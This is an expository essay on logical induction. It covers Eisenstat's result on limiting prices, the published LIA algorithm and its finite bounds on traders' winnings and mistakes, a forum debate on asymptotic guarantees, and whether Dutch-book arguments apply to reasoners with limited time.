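The criterion leaves much open, even after infinitely many days, about sentences that the axioms never settle. Non-dogmatism keeps the limiting price of such a sentence above zero and below a dollar, and coherence links it to the prices of related sentences. Sam Eisenstat proved that these are almost the only restrictions on any finite list of sentences. MIRI (2016), the institute where the theory began, announced his result in its November newsletter as *Logical Inductor Limits Are Dense Under Pointwise Convergence*.

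Roughly, the theorem is that for any coherent probabilities someone chooses for finitely many undecided sentences, some logical inductor has limiting prices as close to them as desired. Peano arithmetic, for example, can neither prove nor refute its own consistency, assuming everything it proves is true. One logical inductor's price for the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent can converge to 1 cent and another's to 99 cents, although both receive the same proofs on the same days.

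Eisenstat's proof modifies the construction of LIA, which sets its prices by balancing the orders of a pool of traders. He adds one trader with a much larger budget than the rest, which holds a chosen price at a chosen target. Say that the target is 20 cents. The added trader buys whenever the price is below 20 cents and sells whenever it is above. If it buys a share at 15 cents, it gains 85 cents if the sentence is true and loses 15 cents if it is false. Weighting these outcomes by the target probability gives

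0.2 × 85 − 0.8 × 15 = 5 cents.

This weighted average is positive for every trade at a price other than 20 cents, so the trader's average worth never falls. A very large loss if the sentence is false would therefore have to come with a very large gain if it is true, and vice versa. But the construction caps the pool's total gains, and the other traders' combined losses are limited, so the added trader's gains are capped too. Its losses are therefore also limited, and the market still meets the criterion. If the price settled below 20 cents, the trader would keep buying forever, and its gains in the worlds where the sentence is true would exceed any cap. The price can't settle above 20 cents for the same reason, so it converges to exactly 20 cents.

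As far as Eisenstat knew, this was the first logical inductor for which anyone could name the limiting price of a particular undecidable sentence. He also proved that the freedom doesn't extend to infinitely many questions at once. Some complete assignments of true and false are so complex that every logical inductor gives them probability zero in the limit, so none can come close to the beliefs of a reasoner who is certain of such an assignment. Eisenstat was unsure whether to think of the space of possible beliefs as full of logical inductors' limits or as full of gaps that no limit comes near. The first description seems more relevant to a person with a finite list of questions.

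Logical inductors can also disagree forever about sentences that the axioms settle. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* answers a question of Eisenstat's by showing that an average of two logical inductors over the same deductive process need not be a logical inductor. The digit program can illustrate why. If no efficient trader can predict the outputs, an ordinary logical inductor prices "run n outputs 7" at about 10 cents on day n, for large n. A second market, built in the same way, can include traders with exponentially more time, enough to carry out run n that day. No polynomial-time trader can exploit this market either, so it is also a logical inductor, but its price for the same sentence is close to a dollar if the output is 7 and close to zero otherwise.

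The average of the two prices is then about 55 cents when the sentence is true and 5 cents when it is false. A trader that knows nothing about the program can tell from the price whether the sentence is true, and it exploits the averaged market by buying at 55 cents and selling at 5. Two reasoners can thus both meet the criterion and still differ by 90 cents on the same question, on one late day after another. A person who averages their prices no longer meets it.

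### One method for every deductive process

Abram Demski, who has done further work on the theory, thinks the 2016 paper was wrong to define the criterion for one deductive process at a time. Someone who knows in advance which theorems a process will release can build that knowledge into an algorithm, which would then rely on it instead of induction. Demski finds the theory interesting because a single method, such as LIA, can meet the criterion for every deductive process, taking each day's proved sentences as input.

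His argument draws on the fact that a market fails the criterion if it starts on day 1 with a logical inductor's limiting prices and never changes them. This is odd because those prices look like the best available. The market fails even if one ignores that no program could compute it. A trader can search the fixed price list for an undecided sentence that costs 50 cents or less, then for a longer "and" statement containing it that costs 25 cents or less, and so on. Buying one share of each exploits the market in the same way as buying a single undecided sentence whose price sinks towards zero.

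Demski considered a weaker criterion that admits more markets for a single deductive process, including this constant one. But he reported an unpublished theorem, proved mostly by Eisenstat, that a method meeting the weaker criterion for every process also meets the original one. This is at least plausible, because no fixed set of prices could suit two processes that release contradictory theorems. The evidence is thin, however, since Demski described the result from memory and warned that it might need further technical assumptions.

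Scott Garrabrant's *Universal Inductors* (2016) makes this generality explicit by describing markets over infinite strings of bits, with a deductive process that releases nothing. *What are Universal Inductors, Again?* explains that a user can apply such a market to Peano arithmetic or set theory by assigning a bit to each sentence, conditioning on the bits for the theorems proved so far, and reading off the probabilities of the others. This works because conditioning a logical inductor in this way produces another logical inductor.

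None of this improves the guarantee for a particular day. A method that prices "0 = 1" at a dollar until day 10¹⁰⁰ and then switches to LIA meets the criterion for every deductive process. Generality also doesn't make the limits unique. Garrabrant asks whether the limiting probabilities of any two universal inductors always stay within some constant factor of each other. Even if they do, Eisenstat's theorem implies that the factor can be arbitrarily large, because his construction also works for universal inductors.

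### Is an asymptotic guarantee a good start?

The forum thread began with a critical blog post by the writer nostalgebraist, who appears in the comments as IAFF User 240. He mainly argued that the criterion is too weak to pick out good algorithms, because you can know that an algorithm is a logical inductor without knowing anything about how it performs in finite time. He compared two ways of finding a root of a function, meaning a point where it equals zero. One is Newton's method, which uses the slope of the curve to improve each guess. The other is to list all the fractions in an arbitrary order and try them one at a time. He described the second as "just trolling you", but under suitable conditions both methods get arbitrarily close to a root, so both meet a standard that requires only eventual success.

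Kosoy replied that much of theoretical computer science consists of asymptotic results, and that the paper offers an existence proof, not a practical algorithm. In statistical learning theory, she noted, choosing the hypothesis that best fits the data is guaranteed to lead to the right answer if the class of hypotheses is not too flexible, in a technical sense. Neural networks of a given size form such a class, but finding the best fit is computationally intractable. People use gradient descent instead (repeated small adjustments that reduce the error), and it works although nobody knows why. She hoped that logical induction would likewise turn out to have efficient counterparts for some large class of problems. She also thought the comparison with listing fractions was unfair, since proving that a logical inductor exists is much harder than proving that the list gets close to a root, which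 is trivial.

These are good reasons to value the paper as mathematics, but they don't help someone decide what to make of a price on day N. The learning theorem in Kosoy's example also has a finite bound on how much data is enough for a given accuracy, while the logical induction criterion has no such bound. Kosoy agreed that resistance to exploitation is, in a relevant sense, too weak a property on its own, but argued that LIA can be expected to have stronger properties. Another reply pointed out that LIA limits how much each trader can win, but not when the trader can win it.

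Mennen thought logical induction's guarantee was less encouraging than ordinary asymptotic results. An algorithm whose running time grows like n¹² is encouraging because problems solvable in polynomial time often turn out to have practical solutions. An exponential-time algorithm is not encouraging in this way if the problem provably has no polynomial-time solution. He considered logical induction roughly like the second case, "lifted from efficiency all the way up to computability", because no computable function bounds the wait for accurate probabilities. Better engineering might make each day's calculation feasible, but he thought nobody could complete enough days to get those probabilities. He accepted that the diagonal theorems give subtler reasons to take early prices seriously, but noted that these theorems also hold only "eventually".

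Mennen's argument shows that a reasoner can't count on reaching the limiting prices by a known date. The same obstacle affects every computable method that eventually gets all theorems right, so it doesn't rule out useful finite-time properties for logical induction. A useful guarantee for a limited reasoner would have to bound something else, such as how often she errs or how much she loses compared with a specified set of rivals.

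The disagreement about uniform convergence ended similarly. Nostalgebraist, again posting as IAFF User 240, was told that a uniform bound over all traders is impossible, and he replied that he was inclined to regard this as "a failure of the framework". He argued that because the paper had introduced its own definitions of traders and of exploitation, critics could fairly question those definitions if they ruled out the most obvious improvement. This seems right, because the impossibility argument depends on admitting traders with unlimited tables of answers and treating them all alike. A definition that accounted for table size might allow more informative bounds.

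His most telling example concerned LIA itself. LIA adds traders to its calculations gradually, in an arbitrary order, so on any given day only finitely many of them have influenced its prices. A version that stopped adding traders at some number far too large to write out would lose its guarantee against all efficient traders, but its prices would not differ from LIA's within anyone's lifetime. Kosoy replied that this version would still resist exploitation by the traders already included, and that each of those can enforce a useful pattern.

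By then Kosoy and nostalgebraist largely agreed about what would matter in practice. Kosoy suggested ordering the traders by program length, so that the market would learn simple patterns first, and nostalgebraist also thought the order was crucial. He was not necessarily pessimistic about a faster version of LIA with a good ordering, but he expected any success to come from the ordering and from the way the algorithm combines its traders, neither of which the criterion specifies.

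## The published algorithm, its cost and the number of mistakes it allows

The logical induction criterion doesn't specify the order in which a market takes account of its traders or how much money each one starts with. LIA has to set both. These choices affect its early prices and put a limit, absent from the criterion alone, on how much each trader can win by any given day.

### How LIA sets one day's prices

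LIA simulates a market and looks for prices at which the traders together can gain almost nothing. It needs a list that contains every efficiently computable trader. No program can tell in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so Garrabrant and colleagues list pairs of a program and a polynomial. To find a trader's order for day n, LIA runs the program on input n for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program has not produced a valid order by then, the trader does nothing that day. Every pair therefore acts as an efficient trader, and every efficient trader appears on the list. The kth trader joins on day k, so only the first n traders influence the prices on day n.

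A routine called Budgeter takes a trader and a budget of b dollars, and creates a copy of the trader that can't lose more than b. The copy places the same orders as the trader for as long as the trader's worth stays above −b in every plausible world. If an order could take the trader below −b, Budgeter shrinks the copy's order until the worst possible outcome is exactly −b, and after that the copy never trades again.

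Suppose the budget is one dollar and the trader has already bought a share of an unsettled sentence φ for 40 cents. If φ is false, 60 cents of the budget remains. The trader now orders three shares of an unrelated sentence ψ at 50 cents each, which would lose $1.50 if ψ is false. In the worlds where both sentences are false, that loss is two and a half times the remaining budget. The copy therefore buys 40 per cent of the order, 1.2 shares for 60 cents, and makes no further trades.

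The copy stays retired even if φ and ψ both turn out to be true. LIA would lose good traders this way if it gave each one a single budget, so it runs copies of every trader with budgets of 1 dollar, 2 dollars, 3 dollars and so on. A trader that exploits the market has limited risk by definition, so one of its copies never has to retire.

A second routine, TradingFirm, combines all these copies into one large trader. It multiplies the orders of trader k's copy with budget b by the weight 2^−(k+b) and adds up the results. There are infinitely many budgets, but LIA can calculate a limit on what the first n traders could have lost by day n. Budgets above that limit change nothing, so it can treat them as a single copy. Since a copy with budget b can lose at most b dollars, the most that the whole firm can lose is the sum of

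b · 2^−(k+b), over every k and every b,

which comes to 2 dollars.

The third routine, MarketMaker, sets the prices. It receives the firm's order, which specifies how many shares the firm would buy or sell at any possible prices, and searches for prices at which the firm gains at most 2^−n dollars on day n, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The firm can gain at most 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2, and less than a dollar in total.

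As an illustration, suppose that on day 2 the first two traders are interested in a single sentence φ. At a price of p dollars, trader 1 wants 0.8 − p shares and trader 2 wants 0.2 − p, where a negative number means selling. Adding up the weights of all its copies gives trader 1 a weight of a half and trader 2 a weight of a quarter. The firm's order is therefore

(0.8 − p)/2 + (0.2 − p)/4,

which is zero at p = 0.6. At 60 cents trader 1 buys exactly what trader 2 sells, and the firm can't gain or lose. The price is an average of the traders' two opinions, weighted by their money.

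But MarketMaker doesn't have to set the price at exactly 60 cents. On day 2 the firm may gain up to 25 cents, so any price from about 19 to 95 cents is allowed. If the same two orders were the only ones on day 10, the firm could gain only a tenth of a cent, and the price would have to be within about a third of a cent of 60. LIA's first few price lists therefore only roughly reflect even the few traders that have joined.

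If an efficient trader exploited LIA's market, one of that trader's budgeted copies would too. The firm contains a fixed fraction of that copy, and the other copies can't lose more than 2 dollars in total, so the firm's gains would also have no limit. But the firm's gains stay below a dollar, so no efficient trader exploits the market, and LIA meets the criterion.

Proofs affect the prices through Budgeter, since MarketMaker considers every combination of truth values, including those that the deductive process has already ruled out. Suppose a trader buys a share of φ every day at any price below a dollar. Before φ has a proof, each purchase adds to the trader's possible loss, and Budgeter stops its copies one after another. Once φ is proved, it is true in every plausible world, so further purchases carry no risk and the remaining copies can buy forever. Traders that keep selling φ now lose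 money in every plausible world until Budgeter stops their copies. MarketMaker then receives steady buy orders with no sell orders to offset them, and since it may let the firm gain at most 2^−n dollars, it has to move the price towards a dollar.

### Why suitable prices exist and why they are hard to find

Garrabrant and colleagues use Brouwer's fixed point theorem to show that there are always prices at which the firm gains almost nothing. This needs proof because a trader's order for φ may depend on the price of ψ, so correcting one price can make another wrong. The theorem says that if a continuous rule moves the points of a solid cube without taking any outside it, at least one point stays where it was.

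If the firm's order mentions m sentences, the possible price lists form an m-dimensional cube. The rule adds to each price the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices, or subtracts the number it would sell, and keeps the result between zero and a dollar. At a price list that this rule leaves unchanged, the firm buys only sentences that already cost a dollar and sells only sentences that already cost nothing, so it can't make money on either. The theory forbids traders from reacting abruptly to prices so that this rule is continuous.

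Brouwer's theorem proves that suitable prices exist but doesn't provide a way to compute them. The exact prices may not be fractions, so MarketMaker goes through finite lists of fractional prices one at a time until it finds one that is close enough. For each list, it calculates the firm's gain under every combination of truth values. If the order mentions 20 sentences, there are about a million combinations to check for each list, and about 10⁴⁰ lists with prices in whole cents. By day 30 the tolerance is a billionth of a dollar, so whole cents are usually too coarse. Budgeter has a similar burden because it has to find every combination of truth values consistent with the sentences proved so far.

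In the forum thread discussed in the previous section, one participant who uses logical induction in his own research thought a practical algorithm was unlikely to look much like the published one. He wrote that finding fixed points is very hard when all one knows about a function is that it is continuous, and that one would need a good reason to do it at every step. Faster methods exist for functions with more structure, but the theory is designed to include all efficient traders, and their combined order may not have that structure.

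The search also affects the prices LIA sets. If the firm would buy φ below 30 cents, sell it above 70, and do nothing in between, any price from 30 to 70 cents is acceptable, and LIA uses whichever comes first in its list of fractions. LIA prices a sentence at zero on any day when none of the traders who have joined would trade it. So if the first 1,000 traders have ignored both a conjecture and its negation, a person who consults LIA on day 1,000 will find both priced at zero.

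Garrabrant and colleagues call LIA's running time "underspecified" because it depends on how one lists the traders and the fractions. They chose their definitions to make the results clear and did not try to make the algorithm efficient. They expect logical inductors in general to trade off the time it takes to compute a day's prices against the number of days the prices take to settle, and they suggest measuring this trade-off as an open problem. A reasoner with a deadline cares about the product of the two, since a method that settles in few days doesn't help her if she can't complete even one of them. Critch, who co-wrote the logical induction paper, later proposed 29 research directions with Krueger in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), including predictive models of bounded rationality.

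Whatever the trade-off is, no program can give a correct waiting time for every sentence, as Mennen's argument showed. A proposition in the 2016 paper rules out even a program whose waiting times have to be right only for theorems, since anyone who had it could use it to decide which sentences are provable.

### A limit on each trader's winnings

The construction contains a finite bound that the 2016 paper uses in its proofs but doesn't state as a result. Deriving it takes three steps, and the figures that follow are calculated from the paper's lemmas.

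1. By the end of any day, the firm has gained less than 1 dollar in every plausible world.
2. The copies other than trader k's copy with budget b have lost at most 2 dollars in total.
3. The weighted winnings of that copy are therefore less than 3 dollars. Its weight is 2^−(k+b), so its own winnings are less than 3 · 2^(k+b) dollars.

If the trader's worth never falls to −b, the copy places the same orders as the trader, so the bound applies to the trader from the day it joins. The copies with larger budgets then also place the same orders, and counting them would halve the bound. The winnings come almost entirely from other traders, since someone has to hold the opposite side of each profitable trade. Traders who hold it run out of money and then no longer influence the price.

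The trader in 20th place with a budget of 1 dollar can never win more than 3 · 2²¹ dollars, or about 6.3 million. If it makes 10 cents on every share, it can buy at most about 63 million shares.

This restricts finite behaviour. As the previous section explained, the criterion permits a market to price "0 = 1" at a dollar until day 10¹⁰⁰. In LIA, if the 20th trader on the list sold one share of "0 = 1" every day after its refutation, it could win at most 6.3 million dollars, so the price could not stay at a dollar for 7 million days.

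The forum participant who explained why no single date works for all traders instead proposed a bound of this kind, a simple function that limits the factor by which each trader can multiply its wealth. He compared it with mistake bounds in learning theory, which limit the number of errors without saying when they occur. He said that LIA already has such a bound, set by each trader's initial wealth, and that it follows from combining the proofs in the paper. The steps above confirm this. A trader that starts with a smaller share of the total initial wealth can multiply its wealth by a larger factor.

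In *Forecasting using incomplete models*, Kosoy (2017) adapts the construction, which was designed for logic, to predict a sequence of observations. A forecaster gives probabilities for the whole sequence, and gamblers bet against it. The hypotheses can be incomplete. For example, one might specify only that every second digit repeats the digit before it. Kosoy proves that for any countable list of such hypotheses there is a forecaster whose predictions converge, with probability 1, to each hypothesis that the true process satisfies. This holds even if an adversary who sees the forecasts chooses whatever the hypothesis leaves open.

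In the forum thread she drew a finite inequality from her proof. Let ξ(k) be the weight of gambler k and ζ(c) the weight of the copies with budget c. If the gambler's worth has stayed above −b up to day m, its winnings by day m are at most

(sum of ξ(j) · ζ(c) · c over all j and c) ÷ (ξ(k) · sum of ζ(c) over all c > b).

The numerator is the most that the gamblers can lose in total. The denominator is the weight of those copies of gambler k that have more than enough money to place its bets in full. With LIA's weights, the formula gives 2 · 2^(k+b) dollars. The first factor is 2 rather than 3 because her forecaster uses exact fixed-point prices, at which the combined gambler gains nothing. She described the inequality as something like a bound on the number of mistakes, comparable to the standard guarantees for algorithms that learn from one example at a time, rather than a bound on convergence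 time.

Kosoy shows that the exact prices exist but gives no program for finding them, and she leaves computation out of her analysis. She remarks, though, that a forecaster always needs more computing time than any of the hypotheses it draws on. The same is true of LIA, which has to run each trader before it can work out a price that the trader won't profit from.

### From dollars to mistakes

To turn a limit on winnings into a limit on mistakes, we need to know how much a trader can bet on each mistake. Suppose that a new theorem comes up every day and is proved the next day, and that a mistake is a price of 90 cents or less on the first day. If the trader in 20th place buys one share per mistake, the bound allows 63 million mistakes.

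A trader that reinvests its winnings gives a much better figure. It starts with one dollar, buys as many shares as it has dollars whenever it finds a mistake, and waits for the proof before buying again. To keep the strategy continuous, it tapers its purchases to nothing as the price rises from 90 to 95 cents. It never spends all its money, so a budget of 1 dollar is enough. Each mistake increases its money by at least a tenth. After 164 mistakes it has at least 1.1¹⁶⁴ dollars, or about 6.1 million, and one more would take it over the limit. LIA can therefore make at most 164 such mistakes after the trader joins, rather than 63 million.

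This guarantee is substantial for a reasoner who faces thousands of similar questions and gets the answers promptly, but she still doesn't know which 164 prices will be wrong. They could be the first 164, or LIA could do well for a million days and then make one of its remaining mistakes on the question that matters to her. A price that is far too low still counts as only one mistake, although it makes the trader's wealth grow faster and so leaves room for fewer mistakes later.

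The guarantee weakens quickly when proofs arrive late, because the trader can't reinvest money tied up in unsettled shares. The table shows how long LIA could keep pricing each new theorem at 90 cents or less if the reinvesting trader joins on day 20 and notices every proof immediately.

| When the proof of the nth theorem arrives | Longest unbroken series of mistakes from day 20 |
|---|---|
| Day n + 1 | 164 days |
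| Day n + 30 | 4,920 days |
| Day 2n | Until about day 5 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Day 2ⁿ | Until a day found by starting with 20 and raising 2 to the power of the result 164 times |

The trader makes 164 purchases in every row. In the third row, it waits until day 40 for the result of its first purchase and until day 80 for the second, and the date keeps doubling with each purchase. The last row is the digit program from the earlier discussion of outpacing deduction, where run n takes until day 2ⁿ. The bound is still finite there, but LIA loses nothing on the mistakes it makes while the trader is waiting, and the bound doesn't count them.

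If bets always take 30 days to settle, a trader can bet on every mistake by setting aside a thirtieth of its money for each day. No way of dividing the money works if the delays grow as they do in the digit program. To keep its unsettled bets within budget, the trader would have to make bets that are too rare or too small to exploit every mistake.

Kosoy handles this difficulty similarly. Her gamblers take only prudent bets, those whose expected profit is at least some fixed fraction of the amount at risk. They also place a new bet only when the earlier ones are close to settled, so that the best and worst possible totals differ by no more than one unit. She then proves that the strategy's expected profits over all days have a finite sum with probability 1. The theorem gives no figure for this sum, so it doesn't fully solve the problem of tied-up capital, even though the sum includes the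 bets that the gambler had to skip.

The delay matters most where the theory looks most attractive. Logical induction is meant to outpace deduction, so its value lies in questions whose proofs are a long way off. A trader can rarely collect its winnings on those questions, and the bound on mistakes is least informative there. The bound is useful when answers come quickly, but the reasoner could often just wait for them.

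### The order of the traders

The figure of 164 also depends on the assumption that the right trader is in 20th place. With LIA's weights, each further place doubles the limit on a trader's winnings and allows about seven more mistakes by the reinvesting trader. Useful traders are likely to be very far down the list, so the number of mistakes allowed is likely to be much higher than 164.

Suppose the list is ordered by program length and the trader we need has a program of 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. There are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ shorter bit strings, so if every string counts as a program, the trader's position on the list is about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ at best. The bound then allows roughly 10³⁰² mistakes. The trader also doesn't join until day 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and the bound doesn't limit the mistakes made before then.

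Much of this comes from the choice of weights, and other choices are possible. The proof needs the firm's total possible losses to be finite, and LIA's weights shrink far faster than that requires. In the thread, the forecasting paper's author suggested giving each trader a weight of 2 to the power of minus its program length, with a time limit on every program. If the reinvesting trader were a 1,000-bit program, it would then have weight 2^−1000 and would allow about 7,300 mistakes after it joined.

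The weights in Kosoy's own paper work nearly as well without using program length. She gives the kth gambler a weight of 1/k² (counting from one) and a budget of b dollars a weight of 1/b³. For the 20th gambler with a budget of one dollar, her inequality limits the winnings to about 5,400 dollars, compared with 4.2 million under LIA's weights. For a 1,000-bit program in a list ordered by length, her weights allow about 14,600 mistakes when answers arrive the next day. A limit of that size could be useful to a reasoner who really had thousands of questions of one kind.

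A larger weight doesn't make the trader join any earlier, however. An algorithm could admit all programs of up to n bits on day n, so our trader would join on day 1,000 instead of day 2¹⁰⁰⁰. But it would then have to run about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs that day and find prices that balance all their orders. In the forecasting setting, all the gamblers in the convergence proof could join on the first day, but only because their bets are limited in size and the forecaster doesn't have to be computable. The long wait in LIA and the impossible computation in the alternative both come from searching through all short programs with no information about which ones are worth running.

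Someone interested in claims about running times could put traders that specialize in them at the head of the list, and the bound would then give those traders small constants. Any order that includes every efficient trader still yields a logical inductor, so the finite guarantee reflects what the designer knew beforehand about the questions to come. A designer with poor judgement can give a useless or misleading trader a large advantage. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* uses this freedom in a construction similar to LIA, in which a single trader starts with most of the wealth.

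Ordering programs by length is meant to avoid relying on a designer's judgement, but a program's length depends on the programming language. This matters little for Solomonoff induction, since changing the language changes each hypothesis's weight by at most a constant factor. It is less clear whether something similar holds for LIA, because translating a program also changes its running time, which may take it past its time limit. When the question came up in the thread, nobody could say whether two languages would lead to similar prices.

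## Whether an argument from betting losses binds a reasoner with limited time

LIA's finite bounds depend on how its designer orders and weights the traders, but the criterion might still bind a reasoner for another reason. Garrabrant and colleagues present it as a standard of good reasoning, modeled on an old argument that anyone whose probabilities break the usual laws can be made to lose money. If that argument carries over, a reasoner should obey the criterion even though it doesn't specify when its guarantees take effect.

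### The classical argument

Frank Ramsey, in an essay published in 1931, and Bruno de Finetti, in 1937, defended the laws of probability by considering the bets a person's probabilities commit her to. If she gives a claim probability p, she should be willing to pay any amount below p dollars for a ticket that is worth a dollar if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. Suppose she gives 60 per cent to rain tomorrow and 60 per cent to no rain. A bookmaker can sell her a ticket on each for 59 cents. She pays $1.18 and collects one dollar whatever the weather, so she is certain to lose 18 cents. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. De Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists against a set of probabilities exactly when they break the laws of probability.

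"Whatever happens" covers only what is logically possible. Suppose she gives 10 per cent to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and it is some other digit. Anyone who has done the calculation can sell her a ticket on that claim for 9 cents with no risk, because the digit is the same in every possible world. Garrabrant and colleagues credit this point to the philosopher Ellery Eells, who noted in 1990 that a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. She would have to be logically omniscient to be safe from every such book. Eells and Ian Hacking both called for a weaker requirement.

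Mercier and colleagues (2026) prove that no program can compute probabilities over the sentences of arithmetic that meet two conditions: every theorem has probability 1, and if the axioms prove that two sentences are not both true, the probability that at least one is true is the sum of their probabilities. If a program could compute them, we could go through all the sentences in order, accepting either the sentence or its negation, and always keep the joint probability of everything accepted above zero. At least one of the two choices always works, and calculating the probabilities precisely enough eventually identifies one that does. This would give a computable list that settles every arithmetical question consistently with the axioms, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

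Any reasoner whose probabilities a program can compute therefore makes one of two mistakes every day, however long it has been thinking. It either gives some theorem a probability below 1 or wrongly adds up the probabilities of two incompatible sentences. Either way, a bookmaker who knows the relevant theorem can make a Dutch book against it. The difficulty comes from arithmetic, since a program can easily compute coherent probabilities for a series of coin tosses. It is unreasonable to blame a reasoner for breaking a rule that no computer could follow.

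### What the weaker requirement gives up

Logical induction weakens the classical requirement by counting only traders that are efficiently computable and have limited risk, and only winnings that grow without limit. Each restriction has a drawback for the reasoner.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's case that a theory of logical uncertainty needs complexity theory partly inspired the restriction to efficient traders. The restriction alone does not exclude Eells's bookmaker, because a program that contains one digit of pi runs very fast. It does exclude bookmakers with an endless supply of facts that no efficient program could produce. Suppose that no efficient trader can predict the outputs of the digit program from earlier sections. Someone with a computer powerful enough to carry out run n on day n can then buy the correct output for about 10 cents every day and make 90 cents each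 time, for ever. The reasoner loses without limit and still meets the criterion. This matters to anyone who bets against people with better computers. The efficient traders also include some whose running time grows like n¹⁰⁰, and she cannot keep up with those either.

The restriction to limited risk is only partly a concession. A classical bookmaker takes no risk, so the criterion also protects the reasoner against some traders that Ramsey and de Finetti ignored. But it leaves out traders whose bets are excellent but slow to settle. Suppose the reasoner prices "run n outputs a digit" at 80 cents every day, and a trader buys one share each day. All these shares will eventually pay a dollar, but by day 1,000 only the results of runs 1 to 9 have arrived. The trader has made $1.80 on those and has $792.80 tied up in the other 991 shares, which are all worthless in some plausible world. Its possible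 losses keep growing, so it never counts as exploiting the market. The criterion rules out these prices only because of traders like the patient buyer, which waits for each result.

Counting only unlimited winnings as exploitation finally excuses the reasoner from Eells's bookmaker argument, but it is also the concession that gives up the most. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but settle neither sentence. The reasoner prices φ at 20 cents and ψ at 30. A trader who buys ten shares of each pays $5 and holds shares worth at least $10 in every world that remains once "φ or ψ" has been proved. This is a Dutch book in the classical sense. By repeating the purchase each day, the trader can make at least $500 if the reasoner leaves the prices alone for a hundred days, and at least $5 million if she leaves them for a million days, yet she still satisfies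 the logical induction criterion as long as she eventually corrects them.

It is hard to see why the difference between finite and infinite losses should matter to a reasoner who will eventually stop. Many philosophers take the lost money in the classical argument to be only a sign that the reasoner has valued the same thing in two incompatible ways. On that reading, a guaranteed loss of one cent is as strong a sign as a loss of a million dollars, and there is no reason to wait for infinitely many cents. If the money itself matters, the size of the loss should count, yet the logical induction criterion permits a finite loss of hundreds of millions of dollars and forbids an endless series of one-cent losses.

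The line between finite and endless losses makes more sense as a way to separate ignorance from failure to learn. Anyone can lose a finite sum to a better-informed bookmaker. But if a simple strategy with limited risk can keep winning from a reasoner forever, she is missing something she had endless opportunities to notice. In an August 2016 draft of the paper, Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that an efficient Dutch book should not be able to exploit the reasoner's beliefs "indefinitely". They left that word out of the corresponding sentence in the final version, which is less precise as a result. Avoiding indefinite exploitation is a reasonable requirement for a method of forming beliefs, but it no longer supports Ramsey and de Finetti's conclusion that something is wrong with the probabilities a person has now.

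### An old dispute about the long run

Philosophers of science have argued about this kind of justification since at least the 1930s, when Hans Reichenbach defended induction by its behaviour in the limit. To estimate how often a coin lands heads, we take the proportion of heads so far and revise it as the tosses continue. We can't prove that the proportion will settle on a value, but if it does, this rule will find it, so we have nothing to lose by using the rule.

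Wesley Salmon, among others, pointed out that countless other rules have the same guarantee. Suppose a coin has landed heads 60 times in 100 tosses. Reichenbach's rule estimates 60 per cent. A rival rule adds 30 divided by the number of tosses to the observed proportion, so it estimates 90 per cent. After a million tosses the addition has shrunk to 0.003 of a percentage point, and the two rules converge to the same value. By changing the 30, we can get any estimate from the same 100 tosses. Convergence therefore doesn't favour any estimate today, just as the logical induction criterion doesn't favour any price.

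Mercier and colleagues think that Keynes's remark that "in the long run, we are all dead" dismisses long-run guarantees too quickly. Statisticians constantly rely on such guarantees, but they also know how fast their methods converge. For example, 95 per cent of the time, the proportion of heads in 10,000 tosses of a fair coin is within about one percentage point of a half. A sensible scientist trusts a long-run result on finite data only if the method converges reasonably fast.

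No such rate is available for probabilities over arithmetic. Mercier and colleagues prove that no program can compute coherent ones, but they construct some that a program can approach in the limit. The program's guesses eventually settle on the right value, but no one ever knows how close the current guess is, or even whether it is too high or too low. They conclude that "a miss here is as good as a mile", so for finite beings these probabilities are as useless as ones that cannot be defined in arithmetic at all.

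The limiting prices of a logical inductor are probabilities of this kind, so the criticism applies to them. It is less damaging to the diagonal theorems, which don't depend on waiting for each sentence's price to settle, but those theorems give no convergence rates either. Mercier and colleagues place their work in a wider project on Bayesian reasoners that computers could imitate. That project includes work by Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando on the convergence of computationally bounded Bayesian agents, and by Lopez-Wild on a computable version of expected utility theory. For arithmetic, the 2026 result rules out the most direct approach, which is to start with a coherent computable prior and update it in the ordinary way.

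The first of two good replies to Salmon's objection is that a method that doesn't converge is defective, even though convergence may be too weak a standard. A method that fails in the limit usually does so because of something it does every day, such as ignoring proofs, which already costs its user money. A defect that first appears after day 10¹⁰⁰ harms nobody, but such defects occur mainly in examples that philosophers and mathematicians invent.

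The other reply is that we can combine convergence with further conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* lists Hilary Putnam, Clark Glymour and Kevin Kelly among the philosophers who have developed learning theory as a standard for scientific reasoning. One condition from this tradition is to change one's mind as few times as possible. Suppose we examine an emerald every day, and that either all emeralds are green or they turn blue from some day on. Someone who predicts green until a blue emerald appears, and blue after that, changes her mind at most once. Someone who starts by predicting a switch to blue next Tuesday may have to change twice. If Tuesday's emerald is green, he must change to "always green" at some point, or he would never be right if the emeralds do stay green. A blue emerald could then appear the next day, forcing a second change. Both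 people reach the truth eventually, but under the extra condition we should predict green today if we have seen only green emeralds.

Unfortunately, the same condition is a poor guide in mathematics. Suppose the question is whether a sentence has a proof. Someone who says "no" until a proof appears changes her mind at most once, and no program can guarantee fewer changes for every sentence. Someone who says "yes" because similar sentences have turned out to be provable may have to switch to "no" after a long wait, then back to "yes" when a proof arrives. Counting changes of mind therefore favours a reasoner who prices every sentence at zero until it is proved. Such a reasoner anticipates nothing and fails the logical induction criterion. A useful extra condition would have to reward anticipation. The limits on traders' winnings in LIA do this to some extent, but they come from the algorithm,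 not from the argument about betting losses.

### A norm for how beliefs change

It may be a mistake to look to logical induction for advice about today's probabilities. The laws of probability apply to what a person believes at one moment, so we can tell from a single list of her probabilities whether she has broken them. The logical induction criterion applies only to how her probabilities change over time. This is reasonable, because a reasoner who doesn't know all the consequences of what she knows will keep changing her mind as she thinks.

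On this reading, the criterion is a test of a policy for forming beliefs, which can be useful to someone designing a reasoner or modeling one mathematically. Garrabrant and colleagues expect that logical inductors can already serve as a "drop-in replacement" for the logically omniscient reasoners in formal models from economics and game theory. A theorist studying the long-run outcome of a market or repeated game may not care how well the reasoner does on any particular day.

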